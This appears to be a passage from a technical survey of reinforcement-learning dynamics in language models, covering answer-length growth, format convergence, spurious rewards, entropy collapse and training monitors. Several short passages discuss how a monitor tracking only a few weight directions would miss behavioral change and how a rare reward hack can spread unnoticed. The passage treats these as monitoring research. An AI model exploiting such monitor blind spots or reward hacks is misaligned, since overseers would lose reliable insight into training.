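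These results are compatible with *The Path Not Taken* (2025), even though it finds that RLVR updates avoid the principal directions of the weight matrices and favor directions of low curvature. In one of the runs by Lin and colleagues, the six steepest directions made up only about 0.2% of the squared distance the weights had traveled by step 40. Almost all the movement was along flatter directions, but the small steep part had a disproportionate effect on behavior.

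A simpler comparison supports the idea that early training brought back a habit the model already had. With thinking switched on and a limit of 16,384 tokens, the untrained model scored 71.4% on the development problems. After forty steps of RL with thinking suppressed, one run scored 70.2% on the same problems. Most of the visible improvement therefore recovered accuracy that the model had lost because the prompt suppressed thinking. After 100 steps, the trained model scored 77.4% with thinking on, 6 points above the untrained model with thinking on, so this gain can't be attributed to the prompt.

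RL also selects between reasoning patterns in simpler experiments. *Select and Improve* (2026) took models that already had two patterns and trained them with RL on mixtures of problems suited to one or the other. Afterward, the share of answers using the forward pattern closely matched the share of problems suited to it.

### What changed around step 20

In the MATH run with thinking suppressed, the slowdown in lengthening near step 20 shows clearly in one seed's results on the development problems:

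| Step | 0 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 585 | 991 | 2,449 | 2,429 | 2,505 |
| Accuracy | 45.5% | 53.4% | 66.6% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| Recovery from an altered digit | 8.8% | 15.5% | 25.7% | 30.0% | 46.6% |

For the last row, the team gave the model the beginning of a solution with one digit changed and measured how often the model still reached the correct answer. Shifting the untrained model along the steepest direction raised this rate to only 17.9%, so longer answers do not explain most of the later recovery.

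To find out why the lengthening slowed, Lin and colleagues divided 512 problems into eight groups and computed the reward gradient $g^{(i)}$ for each. They then measured how much of the combined gradient came from agreement between groups:

$$\hat s=\frac{\sum_{i\neq j}\langle g^{(i)},g^{(j)}\rangle}{\big\lVert\sum_i g^{(i)}\big\rVert^2}$$

This share would be 87.5% if the eight gradients were identical and about zero if they were unrelated. It was 11 to 22% at step 10, when gradients from different problems were still pushing the weights partly in one direction, toward longer answers. By step 20 it had fallen to 1.5 to 3.6%, and the gradients had little in common.

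The 4,096-token length limit during training may have contributed. The share of answers that reached it rose from 2–4% at step 10 to 16–22% at step 20. Unfinished answers receive no reward, so the limit itself discourages further lengthening. When the team shifted the step-20 models further along the steepest direction and allowed them 8,192 tokens, accuracy rose by only about a point, which suggests that longer answers had mostly stopped improving accuracy. Only a new run with a higher training limit could separate the two causes. The loss of agreement was also not permanent in every run. With one seed the share was back at 11% by step 30, although the gradient then pointed, if anything, toward shorter answers.

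The team split the weight change after step 20 into movement along the six steepest directions and the remainder. In the seed shown in the table, applying only the remainder shortened answers by 25% and raised recovery from 25.7% to 39.1%. In the other two seeds, it raised recovery by 8.3 and 4.0 points. Further movement along the steep directions made answers longer without improving recovery.

This order resembles the two stages that Yao and colleagues derived, in which RL strengthens common behaviors before rare ones. But the results here give little evidence that the later steps let the model solve new problems. On the harder MATH problems, the untrained model with thinking on solved 92.8% at least once in 256 attempts, and the trained model solved 93.2%. Later training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

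The later changes are also hard to see in the weights. Models generate text with weights rounded to 16 bits, while the optimizer updates a 32-bit copy. Between steps 20 and 60, 99.9% of the 32-bit weights changed, but 79% of the 16-bit weights had the same value at steps 20, 40 and 60. When the team rounded the 32-bit copy every ten steps, accuracy at step 60 was about 3 points lower. A checkpoint that stores only the 16-bit weights therefore loses some learning that has not yet affected the model's answers.

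### Where steep directions explain less

Moving the weights along the steep directions lengthened answers fastest, but answers also grew without that movement. When Lin and colleagues held the weights fixed along all six directions throughout training, accuracy still rose by 15.6 points, and answers grew to between 1,070 and 2,320 tokens. A monitor that tracked only those six directions would have shown almost no change while answers became two to four times as long.

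The calculation at the starting point also overestimated how easily the extra length could be avoided. To a first approximation, damping the steep directions should have removed 85 to 87% of the growth and kept 87 to 96% of the accuracy gain. In a related test over forty real steps, the team cut the gradient along the six directions to a tenth of its size. Answers were 20 to 50% shorter than in the ordinary run, but accuracy was 6 to 11 points lower.

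In larger or differently trained models, the steep directions contributed less. For Qwen3-8B, they added 1.3 points on held-out problems after 60 steps and the remainder added 1.8, with a sampling error of more than a point. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has no thinking mode to suppress, the six steep directions added 1.3 to 2.4 points and the remainder added 3.3 to 4.4. Neither model's answers grew much, so the fourfold growth in Qwen3-0.6B depended heavily on a prompt that suppressed a strong habit.

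Steepness indicates how easily a habit can change, whether or not the habit is useful. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had a direction about as steep as Qwen3-0.6B's, but that direction controlled whether the model boxed its answers. RL raised the share of boxed answers from 52% to nearly 100%, and accuracy then stalled at around 30%.

The training data can also affect length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) trained the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on two datasets together and its answers grew longer, but they collapsed in length when it trained on only one of the two. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) attributes some lengthening to the common practice of filtering out easy problems, which leaves mostly problems with long solutions.

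### What a forecast could offer a monitor

A monitor can compare the first steps with a forecast made from the starting checkpoint. An alarm that goes off when mean length halves would have stopped the direct-answer run by step 5, while it was improving. With the forecast, the team would have expected shorter answers in that run and longer ones under the ordinary prompt, and could have investigated if length had moved the other way in either case.

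The method requires a lot of sampling. Lin and colleagues estimated the steep directions from 16,384 answers, as many as in 32 of the batches they replayed. Running the starting model under a different prompt is a first check that takes less computation. Here, switching thinking on would have revealed both the long answers and the higher accuracy before training began.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with about 500 billion parameters, describes a forecast that needs only a few dozen groups of scored answers. It uses the share of answers that show a behavior, $\pi$, and the behavior's reward advantage $g$, measured in standard deviations within a group. The log-odds $L$ of the behavior then change at the rate

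$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that the company fitted on one completed run. If $g$ is positive, the behavior spreads, but slowly at first if it is rare, as in the analysis by Yao and colleagues. A monitor could therefore learn about a rare but rewarded habit long before it shows up in the training curves, provided that the habit appears in the sample at all.

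Across 318 training runs, forecasts based on the same principle had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains in each part of the reward, compared with 0.46 for the alternative, an estimate of the best score the model could reach over several attempts. Reflection AI also forecast whether particular misbehaviors would grow or shrink under different rewards, and used the results to design filters and reward changes against unnecessary formatting and template-heavy answers. The correlations are for reward gains, so they don't measure how reliable the misbehavior forecasts are.

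This formula leaves out Fisher sensitivity. It would probably have given the wrong sign for the change in length in Qwen3-0.6B's MATH run, because longer answers had a slightly negative reward advantage. It should work better for a behavior that the model can change independently of others than for one, like length, that combines several habits.

Knowing a model's starting habits without knowing the reward may not be enough to predict how RL will change them. The Tülu 3 models learned certain habits from example answers, and *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked those habits through two later training stages, the last of which was RLVR. Some habits grew stronger and others weaker, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which.

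Two other methods forecast the result of training, not its first steps. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combines models already trained on other rewards to preview what a new reward would produce. In its mathematics test, the preview matched accuracy and length, but both were part of the reward, so the test doesn't show whether the method would catch a side effect. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses the training data to predict whether fine-tuning on example answers will make a model broadly misaligned, and leaves RL to future work.

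A reward can be flawed even when the forecast of early behavior is accurate. Lin and colleagues also trained Qwen3-0.6B to agree with its own most common initial answer to each problem, which was correct only 63% of the time. By step 40, accuracy had risen by 20.0 points, compared with 27.3 in the run with correct labels. By step 100, the gain had shrunk to 16.9 points, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts was 4.9 points lower than before training. Average entropy had fallen by only 0.015 nats per token.

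## How a model settles on one answer format within an epoch

Many models can write an answer in several formats, and an RL run may keep one and drop the rest. Most developers of public models don't publish their training data, so it is hard to tell where the surviving format came from. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore pretrained their own small models on known mixtures of mathematics data before applying RL in *Echo Chamber*.

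### Three formats, one survivor

The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters. Almost all the mixtures combined general mathematical text and code with one or more of three sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format:

| Source | Solved problems | Format of the solutions |
|---|---|---|
| TinyGSM | 12.3 million | a Python function that always has the same name |
| OpenMathInstruct1 | 1.8 million | Python code between special tags |
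| OpenMathInstruct2 | 14 million | ordinary language with a boxed answer |

The team then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They mainly used PPO but repeated some runs with GRPO and with expert iteration, which fine-tunes the original model on correct answers collected in several rounds.

A 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three sources began RL with a mixture of answer formats. Within the first epoch (one pass through the training problems), PPO shifted its answers almost entirely to TinyGSM's Python functions, and accuracy rose the most during the same period. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so at 64 problems per sampling round and eight answers per problem, an epoch is about 117 rounds and 60,000 answers. "Within an epoch" is therefore less precise than "within the first tens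 of steps".

The model became more reliable but less varied. Accuracy based on the most common of 64 answers to each problem rose by about 5%. Pass@64, the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 64 attempts, fell slightly toward the end of training, likely because the model had solved some problems only in formats it no longer used.

Using a KL penalty of 0.01 instead of 0.001 preserved some of the answers in ordinary language. Single-attempt accuracy was about the same, and pass@64 stayed stable. Removing the penalty made little difference compared with 0.001. Under GRPO, however, the model converged on TinyGSM's format even with the stronger penalty. The team suggests this is because their GRPO code applied the penalty in the loss, while their PPO code subtracted it from the reward.

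RL also standardized details within a format. The team pretrained one model only on TinyGSM, whose functions begin by restating the problem between quotation marks. At first the model mixed single and double marks, but during RL it settled on one kind, even though the choice doesn't affect whether the code gives the right answer.

### The best format does not always win

Most of the 150-million-parameter runs settled on the format that had the highest accuracy before RL. How common a format was at the start mattered less. One model had seen OpenMathInstruct1 four times during pretraining and wrote 62% of its first answers in that format and 28% in TinyGSM's, but it still switched to TinyGSM's format within the first epoch.

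When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1, the starting shares were similar and TinyGSM's format was still more accurate, but this time the model converged on OpenMathInstruct1's format. It ended with lower accuracy than the previous model and got worse near the end of training. Under GRPO, the same starting model collapsed and did not recover.

Model size also changed the outcome. A 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on all three sources converged on ordinary language, which at the start had been its least common format and less accurate than TinyGSM's. It still finished more accurate than the smaller model. The team thinks larger models are better at solving problems in ordinary language, while small ones depend on simple code. If so, accuracy in ordinary language may have improved faster during RL and overtaken accuracy in TinyGSM's format.

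Only part of the improvement came from choosing a format. The same 1-billion-parameter model improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a set of harder problems not used in its RL training. GPT-4.5 classified most of the errors that training corrected as misread questions or faulty logic.

### Why some habits spread at once and others late

A simple model of selection explains much of this. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, write one step of policy training as

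$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a)\propto\pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,e^{\eta A(a)}$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $A(a)$ the advantage of option $a$. If a format has the same lead in advantage over all its rivals, each step multiplies its odds, meaning its share divided by the share of everything else, by the same number. Suppose that number is $e^{0.3}$, or about 1.35. A format that starts at 20% has odds of 0.25, and 90% corresponds to odds of 9. The odds must grow 36-fold, which takes ln(36)/0.3, or about 12 steps. A behavior that starts at 0.03% must grow 30,000-fold, which takes about 35 steps.

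| Step | 0 | 5 | 10 | 12 | 20 | 25 | 30 | 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common format | 20% | 53% | 83% | 90% | 99% | >99% | >99% | >99% |
| Rare behavior | 0.03% | 0.13% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 11% | 35% | 71% | 92% |

Both rows follow the same rule. The change in the common format looks like an immediate style shift, while the rare behavior seems to change suddenly around step 25, although its odds have been growing at the same rate since step 0. A starting lead matters little among common formats, because growth at this rate would erase a lead of 62% to 28% in less than three steps.

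This update is idealized. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) compares it with the slower ordinary policy gradient, which also scales the push on each option by its current probability, as in Yao and colleagues' formula. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives the slower form for GRPO without KL regularization and the faster form for GRPO with it. The ordinary gradient is far slower for rare behaviors. With two options and a step size that still takes the common format from 20% to 90% in 12 steps, it needs about 2,000 steps to take the rare behavior from 0.03% to 90%.

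The 2,000-step figure is an average over all possible samples, but real batches are small. If a step uses 512 answers, a behavior with a share of 0.03% appears in about one step in seven. Until it appears and succeeds, training cannot reinforce it, and its share may fall as other behaviors gain. Real runs may not follow either curve closely, because an update on one problem also changes the answers to others.

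The same model may explain why the stronger KL penalty in *Echo Chamber* left a remnant of the other formats. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is proportional to the starting policy times $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the expected reward. If one format is 3 percentage points more accurate than the rest, a penalty of 0.01 lets its odds grow at most $e^{3}$, or 20-fold, so a format that starts at 20% can reach at most 83%. With a penalty of 0.001, the limit is $e^{30}$, which is effectively no limit. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) prove more generally that nearly all the probability ends up on the best strategy if its lead in reward is large enough relative to the penalty.

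### Different strategies for different problems

A single format took over in *Echo Chamber*, but a format's odds can also rise for one kind of problem and fall for another. *Select and Improve* shows this with arithmetic on 11 relabeled numbers. In some problems, the task is to find the result of a series of operations, which is easiest by working forward. In others, the task is to find the starting number from the result, which is easiest by working backward.

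The researchers fine-tuned three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on worked solutions. One was trained only on forward reasoning, one only on backward reasoning, and one on a random mixture of the two. All three scored about 80% on problems of two to five operations. After RL on problems of six to nine operations, the forward-only model leveled off at about 60% on these harder problems and the backward-only model at about 50%. The mixed model reached at least 95% on both kinds in all three runs, mostly because it had learned which method to use for which problem.

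So RL doesn't always reduce a model to one strategy. It probably did with GSM8K because the problems are similar enough that one format has the advantage on nearly all of them. Overall percentages can also hide changes in strategy. In the mixed model, forward reasoning could stay at 50% of all answers while rising to nearly 100% on one kind of problem and falling to nearly zero on the other.

The researchers did not see RL create a new reasoning pattern in these experiments. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) found something closer to that in a different controlled task, where pretraining supplied only basic operations and short chains of them, and RL combined these into higher-level strategies. Growth in odds may describe how such a strategy spreads, but it cannot describe how the strategy first appears, because that growth requires a starting share above zero.

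### How often a rare action must succeed

If a behavior is rare enough, whether RL finds it at all depends on chance. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured that chance with small language models that play a text game. In the game, a key usually opens a locked chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. After the key fails twice, switching to the hammer is more likely to work than trying the key again. The team wrote all the pretraining games, so they could set how often a model had seen the switch.

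Each GRPO run lasted 200 steps of 512 attempts. When the pretraining games showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with groups of four attempts learned it. When the games showed it in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. In those runs, RL cut the switch's small initial probability by a quarter to a half because it kept rewarding the key.

Near the boundary, most runs learned to switch to the alternative for either all of the game's test rules or none of them. There were nine rules, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch for none, 53 for all nine and 19 for some. One run learned to switch for a rule where it had never tried the alternative during RL. So successes on different problems seem to strengthen one shared habit.

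The best predictor was the number of groups expected to contain at least one success with the new action. If $q_i$ is the starting model's chance of such a success in one attempt at problem $i$, and each group has $N$ attempts, this number is

$$\sum_i\big[1-(1-q_i)^N\big]$$

with one term for each group in the run. About 35 expected groups gave even odds of learning the switch, about 10 gave one chance in ten, and about 80 gave nine in ten. (That the rare behavior in the table above also took 35 steps is a coincidence.)

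Larger groups did worse on the same budget of attempts because there were fewer of them. Only 1 of 10 runs succeeded when the team divided the attempts into 400 groups of 256. If 5% of the locks have changed, as for the more reliable rules in this game, only about 20 of those 400 groups offer any chance to learn the switch, and extra successes within a group add little.

Whether the switch is too rare to learn also depends on the budget of attempts. At a rate of 1 decision in 232, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch when given four or eight times as many attempts, almost exactly as predicted. Splitting a fixed budget into restarts from the original model lowered the chance of success because each restart discarded earlier progress.

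The threshold of 35 applies to this game and training recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimizer raised it two- to threefold, but in all twelve variations, the number of groups predicted success better than the number of attempts or problems. The largest model had only 85 million parameters. Still, the result is a reason to repeat a run before concluding that a reward does not encourage a rare behavior, including a reward hack.

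### Random rewards and Qwen's Python habit

A format can also spread when the reward does not favor it. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 at random, with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

Before training, 65% of the model's answers contained Python code, although it had no means of running the code. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. With most of the rewards tested, the share of answers with code reached about 90% within 15 steps, so the odds of an answer containing code grew by about 11% per step. With random rewards the share rose more slowly, but eventually reached 95.6%. If accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift would have raised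 overall accuracy by about 10 points, roughly half of the actual gain. Making the untrained model begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised accuracy by 15 points.

With correct rewards, the share of answers containing code rose sharply, then gradually fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language. An early style shift can therefore partly reverse without intervention.

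Random rewards give every answer an expected advantage of zero, so the odds calculation predicts no consistent shift. Shao and colleagues nevertheless saw code use and accuracy rise consistently. They attribute the rise to GRPO's clip, which limits probability increases for unlikely tokens but not for tokens that are already nearly certain. When they disabled clipping, the consistent rise disappeared, and individual runs went up or down by chance.

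Other researchers have since disputed both the explanation and the size of the effect:

- *The clip.* Chen and colleagues calculate that clipping bias is too weak to provide a useful learning signal, and that it mainly lowers entropy, which does not by itself improve accuracy. They also found gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, which Shao and colleagues' account of Qwen's habits doesn't cover.
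- *Memorized problems.* *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, and only correct rewards produced steady improvement. Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, traced part of the gain on MATH-500 to layers of the network that retrieve memorized answers.
- *Low baselines.* Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object that claims of better reasoning should at least beat the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt, which costs nothing to train.

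Memorization is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed signs of it. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-7B completed the text word for word 21% of the time, against 4% for Llama-3.1-8B. But on a set of logic problems with no such signs, random rewards still raised Qwen's score from 27.2% to 53.6%, and correct rewards raised it to 82.4%. On several tasks where the models started out weak, random rewards had no effect or made them worse.

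*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence from successive checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, whose training data is public. On synthetic problems, random rewards produced large gains only after the model had entered mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected, task-focused data. The gains also varied widely between runs. In one set of 16 runs, the best went from 13.5% to 80%, but the average gain was 4.5 points. A single successful run with random rewards is therefore weak evidence of a general effect.

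Shao and colleagues themselves say in their revised abstract that such gains need not reflect a real improvement in capability. But the dispute is mostly about accuracy, and the increase in Python use is easier to establish. That increase means that a change of format in the first steps doesn't prove that the reward favors the new format. Comparing the run with one or more runs on random rewards would help to show whether it does.

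### Measuring a format's share at each step

The easiest method is to search each answer for a fixed piece of text. Zhao and colleagues searched for the name of TinyGSM's function and for OpenMathInstruct1's tags, and Shao and colleagues searched for the word "python". This takes little enough compute to run on every training answer. However, Zhao and colleagues counted every answer without a code marker as ordinary language, so broken output would be counted that way too. A separate category for unrecognized answers avoids this.

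Identifying solution methods that have no fixed marker requires a classifier. *Select and Improve* used simple rules to tell forward from backward reasoning. Huang, Xu and Li had another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, label the methods in correct answers. Labeling with a model is slower, so a team might label only a sample of answers from each step.

Monitoring should use the same prompts at every step, because a change in the mix of problems can look like a change in the model. It should record each format's accuracy and its share of responses, with the share broken down by type of problem, because an overall figure hides whether the model uses different formats for different types. In the failed *Echo Chamber* run, the share and accuracy curves would have shown the less accurate format taking over. Entropy falls as one format displaces the others, but it does not show which one.

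Sampling cannot track very rare behaviors. If none of 512 independent answers shows a behavior, its true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. For a behavior that occurs in 0.03% of answers, a team would need about 10,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it once. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues instead placed the model at fixed decision points and read off the probability of each possible action, which works for probabilities as low as 1 in 100,000. If a format always opens with the same words, a team could similarly compute the probability of those words on a fixed set of prompts.

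Plotting a behavior's log-odds instead of its share makes early growth easier to see. The rare behavior in the table above goes from 0.03% to 0.13% to 0.6% in the first ten steps. This looks flat on an ordinary plot, but the log-odds rise by 1.5 every five steps. If that line is extended, the behavior passes 10% at about step 20. Under the ordinary policy gradient, the line bends upward as the behavior becomes more common, so the actual crossing would come sooner.

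## Entropy collapse in a search agent and in open reasoning models

A model that has converged on one answer format can keep improving within it, as long as its answers still differ in other ways. But if the answers to each prompt become so alike that they all earn the same reward, GRPO gets no learning signal. Falling entropy is the usual warning sign, and it can be hard to control, as Verma's logs of a search agent show.

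### Five versions of a search agent

Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia over several turns. The five versions differed mainly in how they controlled entropy.

| Version | Entropy control | What entropy did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps | learning stalled |
| 2 | large entropy bonus | rose sharply | incoherent text |
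| 3 | smaller entropy bonus | rose more slowly | brief peak in accuracy |
| 4 | higher upper clip limit | fell later than in version 1 | unstable |
| 5 | Clip-Cov and a new reward | settled near 0.73, then drifted toward 0.64 | best of the five |

In version 1, the agent increasingly repeated its usual queries and first guesses, so the answers in each group became more alike. Nothing crashed.

For versions 2 and 3, Verma added a bonus for high entropy. When the bonus was large, the agent gained more from being unpredictable than from answering correctly. The smaller bonus only delayed this, although according to another table in the same book, version 3 drifted back toward collapse. Verma argues that a constant bonus cannot balance the downward pressure on entropy for long because that pressure changes during training.

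Version 4 let the probability of rewarded tokens rise further in each round, which mainly helps rare tokens. This delayed the collapse long enough that a short test would have missed it. Version 5 added Clip-Cov, which excludes from each update a few of the tokens whose reinforcement lowers entropy most. Entropy then oscillated less and less, and was still declining slowly at step 750.

The evidence for Clip-Cov is weaker than it appears in the table. Version 5 also had a reward that counted good search behavior only when the answer was correct. In a run without Clip-Cov, entropy still stayed up, but accuracy fluctuated. Verma reports that accuracy on two benchmarks rose by 8.4 and 5.6 points between steps 500 and 750, but each test had only about 36 questions, so the gains were three and two more correct answers. On one of those benchmarks, TriviaQA, the step-750 score of 66.7% fell to 55.6%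 in a test with 500 questions, and a later test of version 5 gave 44.0%. Version 5 still ranked first in the larger tests.

### Why rewarding a likely token lowers entropy

Suppose a model chooses between three tokens with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which gives an entropy of 0.80 nats. An update multiplies one token's probability by $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65, then rescales all three to sum to 1.

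| Token strengthened | New probabilities | New entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.79, 0.14, 0.07 | 0.64 |
| Least likely | 0.66, 0.19, 0.15 | 0.88 |

The same push lowers entropy in one case and raises it in the other. A small push that strengthens a token lowers entropy if the token's probability is above $e^{-H}$, here 0.45, and raises it if the probability is below that.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, express this as a covariance. For an ordinary policy gradient with learning rate $\eta$, the change in entropy at position $s$ is approximately

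$$\Delta H(s)\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\big(\log\pi(a\mid s),\ \pi(a\mid s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

The second term in the covariance is the push on each token, which is the token's probability times its advantage. Entropy falls when the tokens that get the largest push are already the most likely.

Because the push includes the token's probability, likely tokens have a double effect. For the same advantage, the least likely token in the example would get only a seventh of the push that the most likely token gets. Rewarding the least likely token would then raise entropy by about 0.01 nats, while rewarding the most likely token lowers it by 0.16.

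The formula assumes that the model stores a separate score for every token in every context. In a real network, changing one score also changes others. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version with a factor for that interaction. Despite the simplification, when Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with one update per batch, the measured covariance and the rate of entropy loss followed similar curves. The covariance started large and then shrank, but stayed positive throughout.

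It was also larger for easy problems than for hard ones. A model's most likely answers to easy problems are usually right, so training mostly makes those answers even more likely. A model that starts out good at its training problems is therefore likely to lose entropy faster.

A small number of tokens accounts for much of the effect. At the first step, Cui and colleagues computed a simpler covariance for each token, without the extra factor of probability. It averaged 0.003 over all tokens and 3.112 over the highest 0.2%. Those highest tokens contributed about 0.006 (0.002 × 3.112) to the overall average, twice its value, so the average would have been slightly negative without them. This is why a method that acts on only one token in several hundred or several thousand can change the whole entropy curve.

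### Does entropy set a ceiling on reward?

In runs with no entropy control, Cui and colleagues found that accuracy $R$ on held-out problems closely followed

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to each combination of model and data. They tested 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy can rise no further than $b-a$. With $a=0.3$ and $b=0.8$, for example, accuracy would be 25% at an entropy of 0.6 nats, 40% at 0.3 and 50% at zero.

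The team fitted the law to the first 36 steps of runs with Qwen2.5 models, then used entropy to predict accuracy over the next 200 steps. The typical error was 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. The law's constants were about the same for three RL algorithms, but they changed with the training data.

A good fit doesn't show that the loss of entropy causes the gain in accuracy. At such low entropies the exponential is nearly a straight line, so any two quantities that change on the same schedule will fit it. Entropy and accuracy did, with an average of 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the accuracy gain coming in the first 200 of 2,400 weight updates.

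The ceiling also applies only to a particular way of training. When Cui and colleagues restricted the updates on high-covariance tokens, Qwen2.5-32B's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 45.8 to as much as 52.2. They also found no relationship between the level of entropy they imposed and accuracy, though there should be one if training simply traded entropy for accuracy. They doubt that the law is universal, because other teams had seen different entropy patterns with different models or data.

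Later work by Petrenko and colleagues supports a looser connection between entropy and accuracy. They found that accuracy correlated with the entropy a run had accumulated up to a checkpoint, which was more informative than its final entropy. Runs that lost entropy early did worse, while runs whose entropy differed only in the last steps performed about the same.

*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods and found that entropy did not predict which was most accurate. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its seven-billion-parameter model solved 71.0% of MATH-500, compared with 77.2% for the best method. A team therefore can't use entropy to choose between methods. This doesn't refute the law, which describes runs without entropy control.

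### What Skywork-OR1's ablations changed

He, Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI (2025) varied the training settings more systematically in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which had already learned to write long chains of thought. In each baseline step, they sampled 16 answers to each of 64 problems and updated the weights once, with no KL penalty or entropy bonus. After 2,700 steps, the model scored 69.2% on AIME 2024, 53.3% on AIME 2025 and 50.5% on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

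Entropy followed about the same curve with 16, 32 or 64 problems per step, and with 4, 8 or 16 answers per problem. It did not collapse in any of these runs. Larger batches and groups improved test accuracy in a similar number of hours, but the number of GPUs also rose from 16 to 32 to 64.

Sampling temperature mattered more. Lower temperatures make a model choose its most likely tokens more often. At a temperature of 0.6, entropy either started very low or fell to nearly zero within about 100 steps. At 1.0, an earlier 32-billion-parameter version of the model had lower test accuracy in the first steps but improved more in the end.

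**Updates per batch.** Splitting each batch into two or four portions, with one update per portion, made entropy fall to very small values within a few steps. Reusing the whole batch two or four times had the same effect. Test accuracy then no longer improved consistently, and the baseline eventually overtook all these runs.

Smaller portions also make each update noisier, so the team trained two more models on batches of 16 and 32 problems with a single update each, and neither collapsed. The collapse therefore likely happens because, in the second and later updates, the model learns from answers written by an earlier version of itself. Sampling more problems didn't help, since entropy collapsed at least as fast with 256 problems and four updates as with 64.

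Making more updates per batch is tempting because it speeds up early progress and adds almost no time. A thousand steps took 116 hours with one update per batch and 118 hours with four, because generating the answers took about 90 of those hours either way. *DAPO* and R1-Zero both made 16 updates per sampling round.

**Entropy bonus.** The team next continued training a partly trained model with two updates per batch and five different bonus coefficients. At 0.0001, entropy still fell toward zero. At 0.0005, only five times higher, and at the three larger values, up to 0.01, entropy eventually shot up and the model broke down.

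The right coefficient also depends on the data. At 0.001, entropy fell steadily on one mathematics dataset and rose steadily on another. In Cui and colleagues' runs, 0.005 held entropy steady without improving accuracy, and 0.01 made entropy explode. Verma's failure with versions 2 and 3 was therefore not unusual.

### When the fall happens

Collapse is often described as an early event, and in many runs it is.

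| Run | Entropy loss | When it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven base models, Cui and colleagues | to near zero | 73% by update 200 of 2,400, 94% by update 800 |
| Qwen3-14B coding agent, Verma | 0.42 to 0.03 | within about 30 steps |
| Qwen3-4B search agent, version 1, Verma | 0.188 to 0.070 | over 250 steps |
| 7B model with two or four updates per batch, He and colleagues | to very small values | within a few steps |
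| 7B model with one update per batch, He and colleagues | gradual decline | spread over a long run |

Even in the first row, "early" means hundreds of updates. If entropy declined exponentially and completed 73% of its total drop by update 200, it would have completed only about 12% by update 20. The real curves started more steeply, so the share completed by update 20 was probably higher, but the published averages don't include it.

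The coding agent is the clearest case of collapse in the first tens of steps. Its training gave a reward of 1 only if all the tests passed, and used no KL penalty or entropy control. The agent ended up writing answers of about four tokens.

The timing of the search agent's entropy collapse is uncertain. Verma's book describes a steady decline over 250 steps, but its preface mentions a collapse at step 30, perhaps a mix-up with the coding agent. The book gives logged values only for certain points and interpolates the curve between them, so readers can't tell whether most of the drop came early.

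Early collapse is therefore common when a base model is trained without entropy control or with several updates per batch. Training with one update per batch can avoid it.

### Remedies and their costs

**Asymmetric clipping.** *DAPO* raised the upper clip limit from 0.2 to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. The upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens. A token that starts at 1% probability and rises by the maximum in each of ten rounds reaches about 6% under the old limit and 12% under the new one.

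*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed each clipping limit in turn and confirmed the direction of its effect on entropy. Entropy rose without the upper limit and fell without the lower one. Training on correct rewards also lowered entropy by itself, so clipping is only part of the cause.

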